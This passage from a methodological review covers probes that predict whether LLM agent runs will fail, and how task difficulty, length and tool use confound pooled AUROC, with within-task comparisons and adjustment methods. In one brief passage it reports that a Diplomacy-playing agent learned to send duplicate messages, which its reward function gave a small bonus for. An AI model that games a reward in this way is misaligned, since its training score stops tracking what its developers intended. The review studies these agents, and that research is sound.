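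The study controls for length better than most. Each probe compares runs at the same round, so it cannot use the number of rounds to predict the outcome. Ruan and colleagues also built a predictor that used only behaviour: the length of the text so far, the number of tokens just generated, the number of earlier error messages, and the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens in the current and earlier rounds. At 95% recall, the activation probe saved 41.6% of tokens for Qwen3 in WebShop, compared with 9.9% for the behavioural predictor. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the probe saved 42.2% and the behavioural predictor 24.8%. Adding the behavioural features to the probe brought no further gain.

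Text length and error counts therefore cannot explain the probe's advantage, but task difficulty still could, because the behavioural predictor used no information about the task's content except its length. An activation at the end of the first action can encode which item the agent has to craft, and items with long recipes are harder. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that hidden-state predictions this early can reflect task difficulty rather than anything specific to the run.

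Ruan and colleagues had four or eight runs per task, so they could have checked this, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports within-task results. The pooled AUROC depends almost entirely on comparisons between runs of different tasks. In round 1, when all 800 runs are still present, at most 1% of the pairs of one failed and one successful run in TextCraft, and 0.5% in WebShop, can come from the same task. Replacing a random ranking within every TextCraft task with a perfect one would therefore raise the pooled AUROC by at most 0.005. Difficulty alone, however, can produce a high pooled AUROC. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a difficulty score that used nothing from the current run reached 0.92 on coding tasks.

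The best hint that probes detect something about the individual run, beyond the task's difficulty, is that the Qwen3 probe in WebShop does better in round 3 than in round 1. Difficulty is fixed before the run, so a probe that read it only from the request should do equally well in both rounds. But the improvement could have other causes. The agent's first searches show what the shop sells, which can reveal that a request is hard for every run. Some runs also finish before round 3, so the probe is scored on a different set of runs.

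If the probe mainly detects hard tasks, overall recall can be high even though the agent completes fewer of them. Suppose 90% of successful runs are on easy tasks and 10% are on hard ones. A rule that aborts every run on a hard task keeps all the successes on easy tasks, so its recall is 90%, but the agent completes no hard tasks.

### Success at each step in simulated worlds

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) wanted to label every step of a run, because a failed run may contain many good steps. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to act in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, and in AlfWorld, a simulated household. To judge a step, they let the agent continue from that point several times and averaged the final rewards. They then compared this average with those of known successful and failing steps, and labelled the step only if it fitted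 one group and not the other. The procedure bounds each of the two kinds of labelling error at 10%, but it leaves out ambiguous steps, which are probably the hardest to classify.

Each layer and step had its own linear probe, which used the activation at the most recent token. For steps 2 to 10, accuracy was 83–100% on ScienceWorld tasks similar to the training tasks. It was 73–100% on new kinds of ScienceWorld task, apart from one result of 50%, and 60–95% on AlfWorld. These figures come from four of the model's 32 layers, and the other layers gave similar results in ScienceWorld.

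Fitting one probe per step controls for the number of turns but not for the task. The label also depends on difficulty, since continuations of a hard task earn lower rewards on average. The timing of the results also suggests that the probes rely on the task. In ScienceWorld the agent's first reply is always "OK", so step 2 is its first real action. The probes were already 100% accurate at that step, and on AlfWorld their accuracy was highest at step 2, at 95%. A probe that relied on signs of trouble accumulating during the run should become more accurate at later steps.

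The test sets also appear to be small. Every AlfWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, as it would be if each probe were tested on 20 labelled steps. With a test set of that size, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so most differences between layers and steps could be due to chance. The paper also reports a preliminary steering trial, where adding the "success" direction at step 3 improved ScienceWorld performance by 1.1%.

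### Decisions to use a tool

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) made tool use, normally a nuisance variable, the outcome to predict. They took recorded multi-step traces from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling data, cut each one off just before an action, and ran the text up to that point through GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens, at six layers of GPT-OSS and four of Gemma, and converted them into sparse autoencoder features. One probe predicted whether the next step required a tool, and another predicted whether the tool call was low, medium or high risk.

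The first probe gave the stronger and more stable signal. A probe on the raw activations predicted better still, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the sparse features because an auditor can see which ones triggered a warning. This is a reasonable trade for monitoring, provided the feature names are accurate.

The labels come from the correct next action in the data set, so the probes predict what the situation calls for, which may differ from what the model would have done. Many visible properties of a trace could help predict the correct action. For example, a request for live data usually needs a tool, while a trace that already contains the necessary result usually ends with a plain answer. The number of earlier calls could therefore predict the label without any information about the model's decision. The risk labels depend partly on keywords, so the second probe may have learned to recognise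 kinds of tool.

Tatsat and Shater also set the highest-ranked features to zero and ran the probe again. This shows which features the probe depends on, but not whether those features affect the model's choice, because the model's own computation stays the same. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this and leave interventions during generation to future work.

### Features that change during training

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the stage of training as the outcome in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The agent, Qwen3-235B-A22B, learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. Two training runs of 25 steps produced 6,400 game trajectories. Yan and colleagues ran the transcripts through another model, Gemma 3 27B, and applied a sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features to its layer 31 activations.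 The features therefore describe the agent's text rather than its internal state.

They summarised each feature's activations over the agent's part of a game by their sum, mean or maximum, or by whether the feature was ever active, and correlated the result with the training step. Most of the main analysis used 900 games from the successful training run. They found that imperial role-play, with references to Napoleon and royal titles, increased during training, as did duplicate messages, for which the reward function gave a small bonus. The agent also began to write duplicate diary entries, which the reward function did not reward.

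Growing transcripts could explain some of these trends, since sums and maxima rise with length. About 60% of all features correlated positively with the training step, which fits this explanation. Yan and colleagues partly address the problem by dividing keyword counts by the amount of text. For the Napoleon features, these normalized counts closely followed the activations.

They also tested whether a description of a trend helped language models tell early text from late text in 250-token samples, which removes total length as a clue. Descriptions based on groups of related features helped significantly in 26 of 29 cases. However, the sample that matched the trend came from passages where the feature was active, which makes the description more likely to help. When both samples were drawn at random, the average improvement was similar. Human readers benefited less consistently. Seven of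 the 12 feature-based descriptions they tried improved their accuracy, and five reduced it.

A further analysis compared the successful training run with one that stalled. From step 6, three steps before the rewards diverged, a classifier using 20 features distinguished the two runs' games with an AUROC of at least 0.8. The signal came mainly from one feature that reflected correct use of the tool for ending a phase of the game. Comparing games at the same training step rules out training time as an explanation. But with only two runs, any lasting difference between them will let a classifier tell their games apart, even if that difference is unrelated to failure.

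Yan and colleagues also put ten of the discovered behaviours into the prompt of an untrained agent, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. This experiment tests the effect of advice in the prompt, not of an internal feature. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests. If the published spreads are standard deviations, ten games per condition give a p-value slightly above 0.05, whereas the reported statistic would fit 20 games per condition.

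### Predictions made before the run

The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* give every attempt at a problem the same score, so they are a useful benchmark for how well difficulty alone can predict outcomes. However, the paper covers mathematics and single-answer coding problems instead of agent runs. The researchers used validation data to choose the layer and the exact token at the end of the prompt, both of which varied by model.

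The linear probes had average AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.85 on mathematics, depending on the model and how it produced its answers. They reached 0.67 to 0.91 on coding problems. Ruan and colleagues' round-1 results in TextCraft, 0.81 and 0.86, fall within the range for coding. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but probes can clearly reach scores this high without any information about how a run is going.

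The study compared its probes with two simple predictors based only on the question, one using its length and the other its words, with more weight on rare ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, giving one answer per question, the probe scored 0.84, the word model 0.64 and the length model 0.61. In coding, the probe and the word model scored closer together, at 0.91 and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the word model scored slightly higher than the probe (0.83 versus 0.81). Much of what these coding probes predict can therefore be predicted from the question's wording.

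The activations also reflect more than one kind of difficulty. On problems from a school mathematics competition, probes predicted difficulty for students with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the models' own success rates with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the average AUROC of its probe on mathematics fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The researchers could still use the predictions to send each MATH problem to a suitable model, matching the accuracy of the most expensive model at about 70% lower cost.

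### Controls in the six studies

None of the six studies compares failed and successful runs of the same task, so none establishes that a feature carries information about the individual run. The only direct evidence about causation comes from the small steering trial by Kaur and colleagues. In the table, a "rival predictor" uses only the nuisance variable and serves as a comparison for the probe.

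| Study | Length | Difficulty | Tool use | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Same readings for every horizon; no adjustment for elapsed steps | Split by task | None | Prediction |
| Ruan and colleagues | One probe per round; text length in a rival predictor | Split by task | Error messages in a rival predictor | Prediction; a hint of run-level information in WebShop |
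| Kaur and colleagues | One probe per step | One test set with new kinds of task | None | Prediction; slight causal evidence |
| Tatsat and Shater | None | None | It is the outcome | Prediction of whether a tool is needed |
| Yan and colleagues | Keyword counts relative to length; samples of equal length | One game throughout | None | Prediction of training stage from text |
| *LLMs Encode Their Failures* | Question length as a rival predictor | It is the intended signal | No tools | Prediction; run-level information impossible |

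## Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task

When the same model attempts the same task several times, the task's difficulty can't explain why some runs fail and others succeed. So if a feature is higher in the failed runs, and the difference isn't due to chance, it must carry information about the individual run. Silva et al. and Ruan et al. recorded enough repeated attempts to compare runs this way but did not do so. Researchers have since made the comparison, partly on the same trajectories, and most of the early predictive power disappeared.

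### Splitting the pooled AUROC

Pooled AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one. Some of these pairs come from the same unit, meaning the same model on the same task, and the rest come from different units. If w is the same-unit share of all pairs, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

A unit with F failed and S successful runs gives F × S same-unit pairs. The weight w is the sum of these products over all units, divided by the product of the total number of failed runs and the total number of successful runs. A_within is the within-task AUROC, and A_cross is the AUROC over the remaining pairs.

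A run-blind predictor uses nothing from the current run, so it gives every run of a unit the same score. Two runs of the same unit therefore always tie, so A_within is exactly 0.5, but A_cross can be as high as 1.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example in which the same agent attempted two tasks from the web framework Django ten times each. The agent solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A run-blind predictor scores each run with its task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second. Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful runs gives 100 pairs.

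| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Predictor's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 81 | Correct |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 | Wrong |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 | Tie |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 9 | Tie |

Here w is 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82, or 0.988. The pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90, which would look excellent for a failure detector even though the predictor does no better than chance within either task.

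With more tasks, w shrinks quickly. If T tasks have the same number of runs, w equals 1/T when their failure rates are equal and is smaller when they differ. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that w was 0.00068 for one model's runs on 500 tasks, so the ranking within tasks had almost no effect on the pooled score.

When a study records one attempt per task, w is zero. Bulut points out that a pooled AUROC from such a study, however high, cannot show that a feature carries run-level information. The researcher can only test whether the feature improves on a predictor built from the task alone.

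When a run-blind predictor scores a run by its task's failure rate, researchers usually leave that run out of the rate, which would otherwise include the run's own outcome. Leaving the run out gives successful runs a higher failure score than failed runs of the same task. In django-10973, where nine of ten runs failed, each failed run scores 8/9 and the successful run scores 9/9. The within-task AUROC therefore drops to 0, and the example's pooled AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.81. With hundreds of tasks, the effect on the pooled AUROC is negligible, but the right benchmark within tasks is still 0.5.

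### Keeping test tasks out of training

Most of the pooled studies tested their probes on tasks absent from the training data. This prevents a probe from memorising which tasks the agent fails, but nearly all pairs still consist of runs from two different tasks, and signs of difficulty carry over between tasks. For example, a probe may learn from the training tasks that long bug reports or certain codebases lead to failure, and then rank new tasks by the same signs.

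Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor on the wording of each bug report and the name of its repository, then tested it on new tasks. Its pooled AUROC was 0.598 on one collection of coding runs and 0.616 on another, but its AUROC within tasks was 0.500. They also tested EarlyEval, a released monitor for early failure prediction, before the agent had acted. Its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72, and its AUROC within tasks was exactly 0.500. They cite *Agent Psychometrics* (2026), whose stronger model of task difficulty reached 0.841 on new tasks using only static properties of each task.

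A probe on activations has access to the same kind of information. In the models that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, a probe could identify the repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00. Splitting the training and test data by task is still worthwhile, because a probe trained and tested on the same tasks could do even better by memorising them. But removing the effect of difficulty also requires comparing only pairs from the same unit.

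### Early failure signals within tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied this restriction to four collections of repeated runs, including the SWE-Bench Verified part of the data from Silva and colleagues.

| Collection | Models | Runs | Tasks | Units with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 926 (22.0%) |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1,741 (27.6%) |
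| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 500 (21.9%) |
| Silva and colleagues | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 203 (40.6%) |
| Silva and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 174 (34.8%) |

Wherever the figure is reported, more than 99.93% of the pairs were cross-unit. LiveClawBench covers several models and ten domains, so such pairs can differ in model as well as task. The task mattered far more than the model. Task difficulty tier and domain alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.568 for model identity alone and 0.845 for all three together.

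The next table compares run-blind predictors with predictors that use the transcript. The "difficulty oracle" uses each unit's failure rate across its recorded runs.

| Predictor | Collection | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Transcript, first 5 turns | SWE-agent | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Transcript, first 20 turns | SWE-agent | 0.746 | 0.653 |
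| Difficulty oracle | SWE-rebench | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| Transcript, first 2 to 20 turns | SWE-rebench | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |

On SWE-rebench, a transcript predictor had no detectable information about the individual run, despite a pooled score of about 0.67. The same pattern appears outside coding. In 10,832 runs of τ²-bench, where agents handle customer service requests, a score that used no information about the individual run could reach a pooled AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the domain.

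Transcripts might omit something that the model represents only internally. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore replayed Silva and colleagues' trajectories through the models that produced them. They read the hidden state at the last token of the agent's message in turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. A linear probe for each combination of turn and layer predicted whether the run would fail.

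The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6 and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one combination, a Qwen3.6 probe that scored 0.551, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A faulty procedure is unlikely to explain these near-chance averages, because an artificial feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.000 in the same pipeline and random noise scored close to 0.5.

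Length predicted outcomes better than the activations did, but only when runs from different tasks were pooled. For Laguna, a baseline using the token count so far, its logarithm and the turn count beat the best probe's pooled AUROC by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. Within tasks, the baseline's AUROC was near chance, at 0.502 to 0.503. The turn count is constant when every reading comes from the same turn, so the baseline's only useful information was the amount of text. Early in a run, much of that text is the bug report and the first files the agent opens, which probably differ more between tasks than between attempts at one task.

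A score near 0.5 could also mean that the study was too small to detect a modest signal. The Laguna analysis used 142 units with both outcomes, and its within-task AUROC had a standard error of 0.0193. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, the true AUROC would have to be 2.80 standard errors above chance (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for power), which is 0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 = 0.554. The analysis could easily have missed a true AUROC of 0.53. The data are still evidence against a strong signal at these turns, since a 95% interval around 0.513 would end at about 0.551.

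These results are consistent with the AUROC of up to 0.83 that Silva and colleagues reported, because the two studies used different labels. Silva and colleagues' probes predicted whether the current version of the program passed its tests, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final outcome of the run. At turn 3 an agent may not have edited anything. The program is then identical in every run of the task, and the outcome depends on later decisions. A probe could therefore detect broken code at turn 40 but, at turn 3, predict the final outcome no better than chance.

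None of the studies described here has tested the original claim by comparing correct and incorrect versions of the program from different runs of the same task. The recorded trajectories contain the labels needed for this comparison.

The distinction between tasks and runs also affects how an operator should use a prediction. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets and counted how many tasks the agent solved. With two million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved about 167 tasks when it started with those Laguna had solved most often relative to the tokens they required, and 53 when it took the tasks in turn. In a separate test with Laguna, they added a monitor that read five turns and aborted unpromising runs. Laguna solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks with the monitor, depending on the budget, but every interval for the difference included zero.

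In simulations, a monitor at turn 5 needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 for aborting runs to help, far above the 0.50 to 0.55 of the early monitors tested. The first comparison makes the ranking look somewhat better than it would in practice, because it used each task's average cost from the recorded runs, which an operator with new tasks would not have. Even so, it suggests that not starting the hardest tasks could have saved some of the tokens that Ruan and colleagues saved by aborting runs.

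### The first tokens of a solution

Bulut found an even sharper contrast in models that solve mathematics problems without tools. An earlier study had used a solution's first four tokens to predict whether it would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84, but it had only one solution per problem. Bulut reconstructed its setup with a public data set of 128 problems, each with 256 solutions from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Bulut's probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849.

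The within-problem comparison used 22 problems with enough successes and failures, which together held 94% of all failures. On these problems, the same probe scored 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), an average that weights each problem by its number of failures. Weighting by pairs, as in the formula above, gives 0.515 (95% interval 0.481 to 0.562). The probe's score remained statistically indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions Bulut tested, from token 4 to token 512.

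The pooled score also fell as the solution progressed, to 0.586 at token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32 onwards. A probe that tracked how well the solution was going should instead improve as more of the solution becomes available. Bulut attributes the fall to traces of the question, which are still present in activations at the first few tokens but fade as new text accumulates. Bulut read the activations from a compressed copy of the model, whose most likely next token matched the recorded one 91% of the time, so a faint signal in the original activations might have been lost.

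In two other data sets, difficulty alone predicted success well. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 problems by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This proxy uses neither the question nor the solution, and for 92% of the problems it was based on a single other attempt. Its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for published probes. For Llama-3.3-70B on GPQA-diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the same kind of proxy had an AUROC of 0.917.

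Bulut also ran a test that works with a single attempt per problem. The baseline used the model's identity and properties of the question, such as its topic, length and official difficulty level, and Bulut then added 15 summaries of the model's uncertainty and hidden states over the first 512 tokens. AUROC on held-out problems rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.054 to +0.167. With only 33 runs in that test, it remains unclear whether the summaries improve prediction.

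In a later check, Bulut did find some information about the individual attempt. Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation, which removes whatever all its solutions share, and trained a new probe on the differences. It scored 0.490 at token 4, reached 0.556 at token 32 and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Bulut then trained a separate probe for each problem. At token 4, the probes for three of the 22 problems stood out, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78, but those problems contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

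The third of these is doubtful, because the best of the 22 probes scored up to 0.76 even with shuffled labels. In the other two problems, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. The model had apparently answered with almost no reasoning, and its activations differed from those in successful solutions from the first few tokens onward. So the signal was real, but it appeared where failures were rare, and the probes detected no signal on the problems with the most failures.

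### Holding the task fixed while the agent varies

A same-task comparison between different agents is weaker than it may seem. For example, across the 9,374 trajectories in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but with the task fixed, successful runs were longer in 263 of 416 cases (63%).

An invented example shows how both patterns can occur at once. A careful agent spends 40 steps on an easy task, 50 on a medium one and 60 on a hard one. A hasty agent spends 20, 30 and 40. Both solve the easy task and fail the hard one, and only the careful agent solves the medium one. Each agent's failures are longer than its successes. But on the medium task, the only one with both outcomes, the successful run is longer, at 50 steps compared with 30 for the failed run.

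Neither comparison isolates the effect of length. Difficulty varies in the first comparison, and all 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents could solve. The second comparison involves different agents, so it partly compares careful agents with hasty ones. These habits were stable across tasks. One agent made its first edit at the start of every task, whatever the size of the required change, while another waited until about step 9.5.

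The same problem would affect a feature read from activations. If a study pools several models and compares runs of the same task, the feature may only indicate which model is weaker. Comparing runs by the same agent on the same task avoids this, but *Beyond Resolution Rates* had only one run per agent and task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did hold both fixed, and their length baseline was then no longer linked with failure. That baseline covered only the text produced by turn 10, so the result doesn't show whether final length differs between an agent's successful and failed runs of the same task.

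### Later readings, weaker agents and complete runs

Within-task signals become stronger under some conditions. In the SWE-agent collection, the transcript predictor's within-task AUROC kept rising after turn 10 and reached 0.653 at turn 20. This makes sense if errors accumulate, because a run that fails at turn 30 may not have gone wrong by turn 3.

The within-task AUROC also tended to be lower for more capable agents. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, its correlation with capability was −0.66. It was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. In the SWE-agent runs at turn 10, it was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest. Weak agents may fail in more obvious ways, for instance by repeating a broken command, but the models also differ in many ways besides ability.

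The individual LiveClawBench figures are imprecise because each model had only about 29 usable mixed units, with three runs per unit. With a sample that small, an uninformative predictor would often score anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. The 0.832 is well outside this range, but the gap between 0.444 and 0.490 could easily be due to chance.

The strongest evidence for run-level information comes from *Divergent Paths* by Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026). They had three models attempt tasks in customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, and collected 50 runs per model for each task that had mixed outcomes in a trial. A text encoder turned every action and every reply from the environment into a vector. For each task, they trained simple classifiers on about 33 labelled runs and tested them on the rest. The best classifier's average within-task AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.95, depending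 on the benchmark and the model.

The contrast with the early probes comes partly from timing, because these classifiers used complete runs, which include decisive actions such as issuing a refund. Timing is probably not the whole explanation, since the transcript features of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached only 0.656 on complete coding runs. Training a separate classifier for each task may also help, because it can learn signs of failure specific to that task. For example, forgetting to check an order number may ruin one customer service task and be irrelevant to another.

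Such signs can be found with less data. Gill and colleagues trained a model called Precog-RM on many tasks to compare a new run with a few labelled runs of the same task. Given four successes and four failures from a task absent from its training data, it had an average AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89, depending on which models' runs it was trained and tested on. Using it to stop runs early while training an agent by reinforcement learning cut computation by up to 47.3% and left performance about the same.

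A monitor can therefore use run-level information if it has earlier runs of the same task for comparison. *Divergent Paths* did not examine activations, so it remains unknown whether they contain information about a run that is missing from the visible text.

### Differences that remain between runs of the same task

Comparing runs of the same task controls for every cause of failure that is identical across attempts. Causes that differ between attempts can still affect both a feature and the outcome. Examples include a search that happens to return the right file, a tool call that times out, and the amount of text the agent has accumulated.

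In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested a probe on a small reasoning model, Ouro-RLTT, answering logic questions. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. In 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, which question difficulty cannot explain.

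The timing of the answer may explain the probe's accuracy. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the incorrect answer usually came earlier in the text than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of all the pairs correctly, but only 52% of those in which the incorrect answer did not come first. It seems to have detected that the model was about to answer quickly. Answering quickly may have caused the errors, in which case it is a mediator, or an early misreading of the question may have caused both the quick answer and the error. Comparing runs of the same question cannot distinguish between these explanations.

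A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens also did as well as the probe, getting 75% of the 73 pairs right. Kirin's results were unclear with another version of the model (57%) and with school mathematics problems (53%).

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) draws a causal conclusion from runs of the same unit, but studies tool use rather than an internal feature. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which each of 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times. Lee defines a task's canonical tools as those used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's adherence is the number of tools that appear both in the run and on the canonical list, divided by the number that appear in either. If the list has three tools and a run used two of them plus one other, its adherence is 2/4, or 0.5.

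In 488 units with mixed outcomes, adherence averaged 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). Adjusting for the total number of turns reduced the difference to 0.053. That adjustment is questionable because the tools used and the outcome both affect a run's final length.

Lee's causal reading assumes that the randomness in sampling a run is unrelated to whether that run would succeed (exogeneity). Since the model, task and prompt are fixed, which tools a run uses depends only on chance, like treatment assignment in a randomized drug trial. Lee supports this in three ways. The canonical tools come from other model families, so similarity among runs of the same family cannot inflate the link between adherence and success. Runs that began with a less common first tool succeeded about half the time (51.3%). Adherence also did not differ detectably between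 successful and failed runs at 10%, 25% or 50% of their length, although these checkpoints depend on when the run ended.

The assumption is plausible for the random numbers, but it is not enough. Sampling decides everything that happens in a run, whereas a coin toss in a drug trial decides only who gets the drug. Suppose an agent happens to misread a spreadsheet, and the misreading leads it both to try several unusual tools and to submit a wrong answer. Adherence is lower in the failed run, but making the agent use the canonical tools would not correct the misreading. The comparisons of first tools and early adherence show only that the runs start out alike, and taking the canonical tools from other model families does not rule out a misreading halfway through. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved variable of this kind could produce the link and proposes an experiment that would change adherence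 directly.

Failure can also lower adherence by itself. In one of Lee's examples, the three canonical tools fetch data, write a file and declare the task finished. The failed run ended without writing the file, so its adherence was low partly because it had failed. This would also explain why the difference between successful and failed runs becomes clear only near the end.

A feature read from activations may be higher in the failed runs of a task because it causes the failure, because it responds to an earlier mistake that causes the failure, or because it reflects that the run has already gone wrong.

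### Tasks without mixed outcomes

A task contributes to the within-task AUROC only if it has at least one success and one failure. If the agent succeeds with probability q on each of r independent attempts, the chance of seeing both outcomes is 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. For a task that the agent solves 90% of the time, this chance is 27% with three attempts and 65% with ten. Studies with few attempts per task therefore discard many tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

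The remaining units are also weighted unequally. With ten attempts, a unit with five failures supplies 25 pairs and a unit with one failure supplies nine, so the average mostly describes tasks of medium difficulty. In Bulut's data, the detectable failures were on problems that the model usually solved, and the average almost hid them because other problems dominated it. Reporting the distribution over tasks alongside the average would reveal such cases.

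Tasks that an agent always fails drop out of the within-task comparison, and they can be the majority. In Toolathlon, 65.0% of the units failed all three times and 12.5% succeeded all three times. Suppose a model misunderstands how a calendar tool handles time zones, and the feature for this misunderstanding is active in every attempt at a scheduling task and causes every attempt to fail. The comparison would exclude the task, even though the feature caused all the failures.

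## Adjusting for length, difficulty and tool use that have been measured

Comparing runs of the same task is not enough when a study has only one run per task or when confounding arises during the run. Researchers must then adjust for the variables they recorded. The adjustment assumes that these variables capture all the confounding. It also requires overlap, meaning that runs with and without the feature both exist at similar values of those variables.

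### Stratification, matching and regression

Suppose a researcher has one run for each of 1,000 tasks and reads a feature at turn 10 of each run. The researcher also records the number of tokens so far, an estimate of the task's difficulty and the number of tool errors so far.

Stratification sorts the runs into groups with similar values and compares failure rates with and without the feature within each group. The researcher then averages the rates, weighting each group by its share of all runs. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, this gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 70% = 45% both with and without the feature, so the risk ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.0. But stratification works only if the runs in each group are alike. In a group that spans 50,000 to 500,000 tokens, length can still confound the comparison substantially. Narrower groups reduce this problem but soon contain too few runs.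 Five levels for each of three variables make 125 groups, with an average of eight runs each.

Matching means pairing each run that has the feature with a similar run that lacks it, and dropping runs that have no match. A looser version equalises the two groups' overall distributions instead of pairing individual runs. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) compares two sets of texts by sorting them into ten length bands and discarding texts until both sets have the same length distribution. With both methods, the result applies only to the cases that remain.

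Regression keeps every run and fits a formula such as

log odds of failure = a + b·feature + c·log(tokens) + d·difficulty + e·errors

The coefficient b is the adjusted association. The formula assumes a particular shape for each variable's effect. If failures jump only when the context window is nearly full, a straight line in log(tokens) will miss the jump, and b will be too large for a feature that tracks very long contexts. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, warn that unbiased estimates may need a nearly correct model as well as the right variables, and that too many variables for the sample size can make estimates both biased and imprecise.

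The choice of which variable to hold constant also matters. *The First Token Knows* (2026) checks whether a model's confidence at the start of an answer merely tracks the answer's length. For a Llama model, adjusting for correctness shrank the correlation between the two from −0.16 to −0.02 on one set of factual questions, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on another. This adjustment tests whether confidence tracks length among equally correct answers. To test whether confidence predicts correctness beyond what length predicts, the analyst has to hold length constant instead.

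### Comparing predictions with and without the feature

Researchers can also measure the feature's incremental value by training one model on the nuisance variables alone and a second on the same variables plus the feature, then comparing their predictions on new tasks. If the second model predicts no better, the feature adds nothing detectable to the simpler measurements.

A probe can predict correctness well and still do no better than a baseline of visible properties. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested probes on the activations of language models that wrote conclusions to reasoning problems. When correctness was determined by keyword matching, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.856, and a baseline of ten visible properties, including length, format and completeness, did just as well at 0.870. When two language-model judges supplied the labels, the baseline was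 clearly ahead for a model with four billion parameters, at 0.947 versus 0.818 under strict marking. Adding the activations to the baseline brought no gain, because these models failed by writing fragments and half-conclusions, which are visible in the text.

Probes on activations read before the answer did no better. A baseline of four difficulty measures, including the number of premises and the prompt length, beat every probe on transfer to new data.

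The activations may still contain information and have an effect. The model's internal state produces the fragments, so an activation could cause a bad answer and still add nothing to a description of that answer. For a causal question, the baseline should contain only information that was already fixed when the researcher read the feature.

Measuring incremental value across tasks can also miss information about individual runs. Kirin found that hidden states early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, yet they still separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Researchers who have repeated runs of the same task should therefore also report the gain within tasks.

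### Removing length from the activations

Researchers can also use residualisation, which subtracts the part of the activations that length predicts. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B on 444 programming problems, each attempted once. The probe used activations from the last token of the prompt. Di Cicco fitted a straight line to predict each of the 2,560 activation values from prompt length, using only the training problems, and subtracted the predictions from both the training and test data.

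Removing the linear effect of prompt length from the activations lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, and more flexible models of length did no better. The linear adjustment may leave nonlinear effects of length in the activations, but these can't explain a score of 0.842 if length in any form reaches only about 0.66. Difficulty can still explain it, since the probe reads only the prompt and has no information about individual runs.

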